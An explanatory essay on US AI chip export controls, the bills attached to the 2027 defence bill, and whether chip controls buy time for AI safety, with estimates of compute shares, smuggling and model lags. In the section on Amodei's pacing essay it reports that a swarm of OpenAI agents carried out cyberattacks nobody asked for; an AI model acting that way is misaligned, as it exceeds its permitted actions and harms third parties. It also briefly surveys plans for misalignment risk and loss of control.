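# Does Opposing AI Chip Export Controls Amount to Opposing AI Safety?

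## What are the chip export controls, and what are their opponents accused of?

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, the processors on which developers train and run large AI models, and to the machines that make those chips. China is the main target. Chipmakers have lobbied against many of the rules, especially Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. Critics of this lobbying say it puts people in danger. Most mean that a rival could harm the United States. A smaller group means a catastrophe that would hit everyone, and their accusation is harder to judge.

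### AI chips and compute

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training repeatedly adjusts them until the model's output improves. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, much of which can be done in parallel. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H200 therefore has thousands of small arithmetic units on a piece of silicon, with very fast memory beside them. A data centre links tens of thousands of these chips so that they can work on one model together. The memory and links also matter because the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data.

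Chips are the obvious target for a government that wants to hold back another country's AI. They provide compute, the total processing power that a developer can use. Researchers showed around 2020 that language models improve fairly predictably as the compute used to train them grows, and the leading developers have been buying chips on that basis since. Compute also limits how many copies of a finished model can run at once and how long each can work on a problem. Better algorithms can make up for part of a shortage, but chips are easier to stop at a border because they have to be shipped, while algorithms can spread through published papers or engineers who change jobs. Few companies design good chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones and depends on machines from a few suppliers, of which ASML of the Netherlands is the hardest to replace.

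### How a licence rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods. Each entry has a code and, usually, a technical threshold. A seller checks the product against the list, then checks the destination and the buyer. If the combination requires a licence, the seller applies to the bureau, which decides together with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they can apply to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

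The effect of the controls depends heavily on the standard the bureau uses to review applications. Under a "presumption of denial," it refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Under "case-by-case" review, it weighs each application on its merits. Switching from the first standard to the second can open a market without any change to the list of controlled goods.

The main threshold for AI chips is set on a score that the regulations call total processing performance, which is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia lists the H200 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is roughly 15,800. A second measure, performance density, divides the score by the area of the silicon, so that a maker cannot avoid the rule by selling several small chips in place of a big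 one.

### From the first rule to the H200 licences

The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded both a processing threshold and a threshold for the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the bureau replaced the link test with one for performance density, which brought both products under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a processing score just under 2,400. It has limited processing power but fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

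In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a framework that sorted all countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy AI chips almost freely, China and other adversaries could not buy them at all, and the rest faced limits on quantity. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

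In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which amounted to a ban. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose score is more than six times the H20's. A January 2026 rule put this into effect by moving chips of that class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* notes that the new policy also imposed a 25% fee on exporters.

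By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved the transfer of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested. These figures come from a House Foreign Affairs Committee report, which the Associated Press summarised in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia, however, described its own shipments as limited, and in November 2026 said it had stopped sending H200s to China despite the approvals.

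Chinese firms could also use chips that nobody could legally sell them by renting time on machines in third countries and working on them remotely. The Commerce Department moved against this in mid-November with an interim final rule (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the proper restrictions were now in place and that older chips needed no further restrictions.

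As of the start of December 2026, the administration bars sales of Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Blackwell, to China. It permits sales of the older H200 case by case, though Nvidia is not shipping it, and it has restricted remote access to the latest chips. These policies all rest on executive rules, which an administration can change quickly, as the history above shows.

### The three bills in Congress

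Members of both parties want to write the restrictions into law. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Congress was pushing for tighter limits while the administration loosened some existing ones. An earlier attempt, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. It passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare.

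The AI OVERWATCH Act is the broadest of the three current bills. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate version on 30 April 2026, and its co-sponsors include Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) sorts data-centre chips into two tiers.

The lower tier begins at a score of 4,800, or below that if the chip is dense or has fast memory or links. Each sale to a company from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba would need its own licence. At least 30 days before approving a licence, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress the application and four certifications: that the buyer does not and will not support its country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities; that American customers will not face shortages; that the sale will not erode America's lead in installed computing power; and that it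 will not harm national security.

The upper tier begins at 21,000, and there the department would have to refuse every application. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, gives Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips as the example. Set against the makers' specifications, the thresholds sort Nvidia's main products like this:

| Chip | Score (approximate) | Treatment under the bill as introduced |
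|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | Licence for each sale, because its memory is fast |
| H200 | 15,800 | Licence for each sale |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Ban |

Some provisions are stricter than the summaries suggest. The bill would cancel all existing licences for lower-tier chips on the day it became law. It would then block new ones until two weeks after the department delivers an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", for which the bill sets no deadline. A chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 falls into the banned tier at 4,800 instead of 21,000, so Nvidia could not design a new product just under the higher threshold. The bill loosens the rules in one respect, by letting American companies that earn "trusted" status send chips to their own data centres abroad without a licence, except in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

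Accounts differ on how long the ban would last. As introduced, it has no end date. The 24-month period in the text is how long the department must wait, after delivering the strategy, before it may change the thresholds. In July, Banks's office announced in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the version in the Senate defence bill extends the existing prohibition "for 18 months". A news report that the office reposted a day later, *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), says the ban shrank from two years to 18 months. Perhaps "two years" loosely described the 24-month wait, or perhaps negotiators worked from another draft and added a true expiry date. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) gives the length as "at least 18 months", which fits either reading. A ban that lapses in mid-2028 is much weaker than a permanent one, especially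 for anyone worried about a catastrophe some years off.

The Senate text of April gives Congress notice of a chip sale but no new power to stop it. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version that Representative Brian Mast offered for the House defence bill in June, would let Congress block a licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. But a joint resolution needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so a president who wanted the sale could usually have it.

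The Chip Security Act addresses the smuggling of restricted chips to China. Rocco writes in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that exported chips would have to carry a mechanism that verifies their location, while Faisal describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. A related amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June refers more loosely to "chip security mechanisms", which would have to be technically feasible and cost-effective. It would also require the department to consult industry and outside experts about them.

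The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. It would press allied countries to align their export rules with America's, so that China could not buy from Dutch or Japanese suppliers what American ones may not sell. According to Faisal, whose report draws on Bloomberg, the act would restrict the sale and servicing of equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead. ASML has a good deal at stake, since it expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

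All three bills are being considered as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027. Congress has passed this annual defence bill every year for more than half a century, and members often attach measures to it that might fail alone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three by July, when Senate leaders put them into a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill. Beijing objected, and a spokesman for its embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) reported that the bills gained momentum after a scandal in November 2026 over an undisclosed relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating for possible diversion of chips to China.

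On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, writing a day later, says Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill. The final text was due within days. The measures are not yet law, and their terms could change until the text appears and both chambers vote on it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was as high as 65%.

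### Two accusations

Opponents of these measures include many technology companies, which don't all object to the same bills, and the Chinese government, which objects to all of the measures. Bessent also saw no need for further limits on older chips. Most of the accusations are against Nvidia and Huang personally.

Senators made the most prominent accusations on 3 December at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*, where Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was the only witness. "We are here today because our national security was jeopardized," Scott said at the start, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Scott complained chiefly about compliance, citing smuggling, middlemen in third countries, and Chinese developers who reach American chips remotely. The complaint was partly conditional,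 since Scott promised to look into who knew what. Warren went further and accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk". She alleged that Huang had lied to the public and to investors to justify sales to China, and she blamed the government for allowing them. Banks came closest to accusing Huang of wrongdoing for opposing the controls in itself, by pressing him on Nvidia's lobbying against the GAIN AI Act.

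All three senators were talking about national security, which means protecting one state from its rivals. AI safety instead means reducing the chance that AI causes large-scale harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. The two aims overlap, since a hostile government using AI to design a biological weapon would be a failure of both. But if the Chinese army used American chips to plan its logistics better, that would be a problem for American security and hardly one for AI safety. And if an American laboratory lost control of its own model, the harm could be enormous even with no rival involved and no chips exported.

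In her opening statement, Warren called for limits on the unlimited development of AI, which is at least close to a safety concern. But she then argued against chip sales to China "no matter your view of AI regulation generally", so on her account a person could have no worries about AI and still condemn Huang.

The bills also emphasise security. None of the four certifications in the AI OVERWATCH Act concerns accidents or the loss of human control, and the Commerce Department would have to write a strategy "to win the artificial intelligence race". In the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), Banks speaks of an "AI arms race" that will decide military superiority. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for safeguards on AI, endorsed the three bills in July with a statement about American leadership and Chinese military modernisation.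 Some of these supporters may care about catastrophe and have chosen the argument that wins votes, but the charge they make in public is about security.

The second accusation comes from people whose main concern is what AI itself might do. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that withholding chips from China would give democracies time they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. He likened the commercial case for selling the chips to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons and then boasting that an American firm had made the casings. The essay mixes the two concerns, since Amodei also fears what an autocracy would do with powerful AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose AI newsletter treats human extinction as the central danger, has repeatedly attacked Nvidia's campaign for sales to China.

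Their charge is that the controls lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, that Nvidia and others have weakened or delayed the controls for the sake of revenue, and that Nvidia and the others therefore share the blame for the added risk. The first two claims are factual, and either could be false even if the other is true. The third is moral, and it depends partly on what the company believed and how hard it tried to find out. Proof that Nvidia's chips had strengthened the Chinese army would largely establish the senators' case, but it would do little to support this charge unless the same evidence showed that the chips had made an accident, misuse or a loss of control more likely.

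## How are the controls supposed to make AI safer?

Supporters of export controls hope to give American developers more time to work on safety. With fewer chips, Chinese developers have less compute and fall further behind. This increases the American lead, meaning the time by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. American developers can then slow down and work on safety without losing first place. This safety case is indirect, because keeping an AI chip out of China does not make any model behave better, and the chip may well end up in an American data centre instead. Any of these steps can fail, and the last is a choice that American companies or their government would have to make.

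### From fewer chips to a longer lead

The first step depends on the controls keeping out more chips than smugglers and Chinese factories can supply. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei argued that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide ten billion dollars' worth. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models had just alarmed American investors, reportedly had about 50,000, which Amodei thought far too few to show that the controls had failed.

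In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used projections for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much compute as China that year. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if Washington also permitted the chip sales then under discussion, about 1.7 times as much. These forecasts depend a good deal on enforcement, for which Alexander says the Bureau of Industry and Security had only about $50 million a year.

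The number of chips in a country does not fully determine how much compute its developers have. Chinese firms can rent machines abroad, a gap the Commerce Department moved to close in November. China can also concentrate its chips in a few companies. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's stock was within a factor of two or three of that of the major American AI companies, so a ten-to-one national shortage need not leave the best Chinese developer ten times short.

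The third step turns compute into time. Amodei's illustration is that a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Meanwhile better methods keep cutting the cost of reaching any given level, by a factor of perhaps four each year on Amodei's guess. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can therefore match today's best model once methods have become ten times more efficient. At a factor of four a year, that takes log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7 years. Alexander independently gives one to two years for a tenfold advantage. The same formula, applied to the three projections, gives this:

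| Projection for 2026 | American compute added, relative to Chinese | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 times | 2.5 years |
| Smuggling at the usual rate | 10 times | 1.7 years |
| Chip sales permitted | 1.7 times | 5 months |

The conversion is rough because it treats the compute each side added in one year as the compute behind its best model, and treats a guess about efficiency as a constant. It fits DeepSeek reasonably well, though with only one company the fit could be luck. A two- to threefold compute shortage implies a delay of 6 to 10 months, and Amodei judged DeepSeek's model to be about level with American models 7 to 10 months older.

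The lead also depends on more than compute. A developer can use distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers, to gain some of that model's ability with fewer resources. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic warned in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap this way. Anthropic argues that chips still matter most among the things a government can affect, which is a narrower claim than saying that chips decide the lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

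It is also somewhat unclear what "the lead" refers to. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country can have the best model while the other has better robots, more factories that use AI, or stronger cyber defences. This seriously weakens the argument that better models lead to military power. It weakens the safety case less, because that case mostly concerns the few most capable models, which are the ones people fear losing control of.

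The next section examines evidence on how far the controls have held back Chinese developers. For now, this section assumes that they work as intended and the lead grows.

### What the lead is for

The purpose of the lead has shifted in Amodei's essays. The January 2025 essay describes two possible worlds. In one, China gets millions of chips, both countries have extremely powerful AI, and China may pull ahead because it can direct more talent and money to military uses. In the other, only America and its allies have such AI, at least for a while. Amodei saw a chance that they could make this temporary lead last, because AI systems can eventually help make even smarter AI systems. The stated goal was to keep authoritarian countries from military dominance. Nothing in the essay involves slowing down. If anything, it recommends using the lead to go faster, through the same process that Amodei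 was warning about in September 2026.

By early 2026, in the essay that compared chip sales to arming North Korea, Amodei had added safety to his case for chip controls, but he did not yet favour a deliberate slowdown. *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January he considered slowing or stopping AI basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* listed chip controls among the steps that keep options open but are not enough.

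The full argument appears in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), which called for developers to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason was that AI had started to speed up the building of its successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. On this account, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how powerful AI goes wrong, but researchers could use a pause now to study the ways today's models go wrong.

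As Bauschard reports the argument, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China, or else projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party could overtake them. Chip controls are a way to extend that lead and so allow a longer slowdown. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the same essay calls for Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

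At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still wanted to work with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also still rejected an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei asks for all three chip bills now attached to the defence bill. Mowshowitz argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

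### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, the best American models would be 6 months ahead of the best Chinese ones without controls and 12 months ahead with them. The gain for safety is the part of the added 6 months that American developers spend on safety, for instance by holding a model back while they test and repair it. The gain is 1.5 months if they spend a quarter of the added time this way, and zero if they spend none, however well the controls worked. This part of the case for controls therefore depends on how American developers use the extra time.

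How much the 6 months help with safety depends on where they came from. If the controls slowed China, American companies are still on their original schedule and have room to extend it. But the lead can also grow because American companies speed up. One argument Astral Codex Ten gives for controls is that every chip sold to China is one that America cannot use. That argument is awkward for someone worried about loss of control, because chips diverted to American companies help them reach dangerous capabilities sooner. The companies would then have to give up part of the lead just to return to their original schedule.

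A company acting alone may be unable to use the time that the controls gain for the country, because it also has American competitors. Suppose the second-best American company is 2 months behind the best. The best one can then hold back for only about 2 months before it loses first place, whether China is 6 months behind or 12. The controls don't change the gap between the two American companies. The second step of Amodei's September plan is meant to address this problem by having companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

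Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans for keeping AI under control by how much political will exists. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation, which allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months, then hands over to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily. In Plan D, there is hardly any support within the company, and a small team does what it can with limited compute. Plan E covers situations with even less will.

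The 12 months in the example look long enough for Plan B on this list. But Plan B also needs a government that wants to use the time for safety, and export controls don't provide one. Controls affect how long the lead is, while Greenblatt's plans differ mainly in who is willing to use it. In Plan D, controls could double the lead again without giving the small team any more time.

There is also no agreement on how much time safety requires. Alexander looked at the rules then under debate in California, New York and Washington, which mostly required companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they found. People at AI companies suggested that the rules would add about 1% to the cost of training, and Alexander allowed another 1% for the next round of rules. Together, these would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to 9.8-fold, a loss of about five days by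 the conversion above.

Alexander criticized people who oppose safety rules for fear of losing to China but support chip sales that would reduce America's advantage far more. Those positions are inconsistent, but the same figures also weaken one argument for the controls. The rules would slow America so little that it could adopt them and stay ahead with almost any lead, including the 5 months in the bottom row of the table. A longer lead helps safety only if the safety measures cause long delays, such as keeping a finished model out of use for months.

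Amodei's year or two is a lot of time in that sense. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the research group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far shorter than that. The 1.5 months in the example are about an eighth of the smallest useful amount on Amodei's view, and a negligible part of what Lifland thinks is needed.

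### Fewer developers, less misuse and a bargaining asset

Supporters have three further arguments, which rely less on American companies choosing to slow down.

One argument is that controls limit the number of developers who can build the most dangerous systems. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* makes this argument by analogy with nuclear weapons. It ranks stopping the technology's spread while talking to the other side about safety as the best policy, followed by stopping the spread alone, then talking alone. In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company were at or near the frontier, and that whether the Chinese company stayed there depended on how many chips it could get. Even a drop from six developers to five would matter if the Chinese company fell behind, because Congress can pass a law that binds every American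 developer, but a Chinese developer would come under the same rules only through an agreement with Beijing.

Silicon Ranch concedes that the controls favor some countries over others. People everywhere might agree that few people should control powerful AI but disagree about who they should be, so Americans should not expect Chinese researchers to support the controls. The post also doubts that safety requires holding back today's Chinese models, which it considers well short of dangerous. It suggests banning chip sales while giving Chinese companies broad remote access to American-controlled computing, with checks for dangerous work. American policy, by contrast, has restricted both chip sales and remote access.

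Another argument is that the controls could keep a hostile state from misusing AI. Bauschard quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects could put their government in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Any protection the controls give against this doesn't depend on American companies slowing down. This is mostly a national security argument, though it becomes one about catastrophic risk if the harm is large enough. Alexander believes that China is content to stay a year or two behind on models and plans to win by building them into robots, drones and missile targeting faster than America does. If he is right, the argument is weaker, because an army that is a year behind can still use last year's model. A chip shortage might still help, since it also limits how many copies of a model an army can run.

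America could also offer to relax the controls in return for limits on dangerous AI development that both sides could verify. This use is potentially the most valuable of the three, because an agreement is what gives Greenblatt's Plan A ten years, rather than the months or years of his other plans. Alexander notes that the tags proposed for tracking smuggled chips would also be a key technology for monitoring an international pause.

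However, the controls are useful in bargaining only if the United States is prepared to give them up. Amodei proposes to keep them during talks, and the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on the most powerful chips would leave a president less to offer. According to Stan, three Chinese researchers told the state-run Global Times that Amodei wants cooperation and containment at the same time. China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that America seeks technological hegemony. Such statements are partly for show. But if the controls made an agreement less likely, the loss could easily outweigh any gain from a longer lead, a possibility that a later section considers.

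### What American developers committed to in 2026

The idea that American companies would use their lead to improve safety was mostly hypothetical before this autumn and is slightly less so now. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents, and Amodei says the work has begun. Such evaluators could tell whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing so, though they don't slow anything down by themselves.

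Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). About three such waits would add up to the 1.5 months in the example, if staff used them for safety work and did not make up the time elsewhere. OpenAI disclosed that it paused training of its most capable models in September. That is the clearest case so far of an American developer giving up some of its lead, although nothing obliges OpenAI to do it again. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now call for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, to be raised only as developers prove their safeguards. Parekh points out that they do not specify a waiting period, a role for government or a means of enforcement.

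Amodei wants Congress to provide the enforcement. The November proposal would let an agency block a training run when a model's abilities exceed its safeguards, and would set a legal limit on recursive self-improvement. The heads of the AI companies have signed a White House accord that, according to Amodei, recommends industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of evaluators. But Congress has passed no law requiring anyone to slow down. As of early December, American developers have firmly promised to use some of their lead, but only a small part of it.

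### If the leader races anyway

Critics reply that being ahead makes a leader no safer if it races anyway, and they have evidence of racing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies competing for market share and investors' money with few restraints, and says that Anthropic is currently winning. Karpf acknowledges that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September call. But the pressures on these companies come from their American competitors and the stock market, so a weaker China would not relieve them.

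Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front of AI development so that competitors copy its safety practices. Staying near the front also pushes competitors to go faster. If the practices they copy are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks they are, AI development speeds up without enough added safety.

Alvin Wang Graylin disputes an earlier assumption, that China would keep going if America slowed. He called it "complete BS" on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. If he is right, American developers could slow down without a long lead, and the controls are a costly answer to a problem that does not exist. But no one has tested his claim, because America has not slowed down enough for China to respond, and the consequences of being wrong would be serious.

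Defenders of the controls can answer that a lead is necessary for a slowdown, though not sufficient. Under Amodei's rule, democracies can slow only by the amount they are ahead. With no lead, they cannot slow down, and anyone who opposes a safety law can point to China. That excuse is much weaker with a one-year lead. Congress might pass a slowdown law in 2027 or 2028, but it could not then recall the chips that Nvidia had sold in the meantime. On this view, the controls are worth some sacrifice because they keep a slowdown possible, even if it never happens.

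Two of the critics accept much of this. Mowshowitz supports all three chip bills, despite not having read them in full. Lifland would first pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Lifland would try to slow China down to buy time only if that failed and China seemed set on racing regardless.

The defenders' answer seems right, but it makes the safety value of the controls depend on a second policy that does not yet exist. If there is a fair chance that Congress or the companies will use a longer lead to slow down, the controls are worth having for that reason alone, provided that they work and do not ruin the prospects of an agreement. If the chance is close to zero, the main remaining argument for the controls is about misuse by a hostile state, which is much closer to the senators' concern than to Amodei's. The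 AI OVERWATCH Act does little to raise that chance, since it would not require American developers to use any of the lead for safety.

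## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI or sped up China's own chip industry?

The controls have probably done both, but so far they have deprived China of far more compute than they have prompted it to make. Chinese developers have roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, and their best models trail the best American ones by some months. China is replacing foreign chips and chipmaking tools with its own faster than before, but from a low base. In most forecasts, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, stays far behind Nvidia until at least 2030. The years after that are much harder to predict.

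### China's share of the world's compute

Most of the numbers come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses sales estimates, customs data and company accounts to work out who has AI chips. It measures them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. An H200 also counts as one, since it has the same processing power and differs mainly in its memory.

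Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, so the Chinese share comes to about one million. That count leaves out smuggled chips and machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A newer count, in an October entry in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, groups chips by country instead of by owner, mainly using customs records. It found that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Yam News report on the same data. China has about 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip is only a little more than half as powerful as the worldwide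 average.

The controls do not explain the whole gap, because Chinese AI companies also have much less money. Epoch estimates that the six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, Lifland's research group, cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. If the controls had no effect on spending, that fourfold difference would account for most of a sevenfold difference in compute and leave a factor of about 1.8 for the controls. But the controls also stop Chinese companies from buying some chips they would otherwise pay for, so 1.8 is probably too low.

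### Smuggled and rented chips

Huang told senators on 3 December that he believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites another estimate of over 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025 alone. Chinese companies openly owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 5% of the world total. Adding Epoch's median would raise China's share to about 8%.

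Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China records imports by the country that made the goods, while Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears as an import from Taiwan in China's records but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Trade records never match exactly, and the category includes unrestricted servers. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they were AI servers. The article puts their total value at about $11 billion or more in 2026. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*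 (Juniewicz) had found a smaller gap for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

If the figure for 2026 is about right, Amodei was wrong to think that smugglers would struggle to hide ten billion dollars' worth of chips. But at $400,000 a server, $11 billion buys about 27,000 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds the usual eight. That is far fewer than the millions of chips that Amodei expected the most powerful AI to need.

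Renting chips is simpler than smuggling them and was generally legal until November. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. When Nvidia audited the company, it found about 86,000 chips and could not locate the other 50,000, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

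Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute. Together with Epoch's estimate for smuggling, this implies that Chinese companies rent roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, along with an end to the H200 licences, would double the gap between American and Chinese compute in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. This roughly fits Grunewald's estimate, since halving China's compute would double the gap.

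The November rule on remote access also adds licence requirements for five countries where smuggling is common. But Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The House has again passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the government firmer legal authority over rented compute, but industry groups and foreign governments are resisting it, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports.

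Smugglers also have to bring in more chips each year to keep the same share of the world's AI compute. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this compute has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022. The 660,000 smuggled units were about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025. At that growth rate, they would be about 1% a year later.

### How far behind the models are

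In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 in the spring and judged it about 8 months behind. The AI Futures Project had earlier estimated a lag of 3 to 6 months.

Some observers see almost no gap. *US vs China*, an online collection of statistics, cites Stanford's AI Index 2026 for a difference of 2.7 percentage points between the top American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China and the rich democracies level in AI models but the democracies dominant in chips. A small difference in scores can still mean a lag of several months, because scores bunch together near the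 top of a test. Even so, these comparisons suggest that a lead in chips does not guarantee a lead in models.

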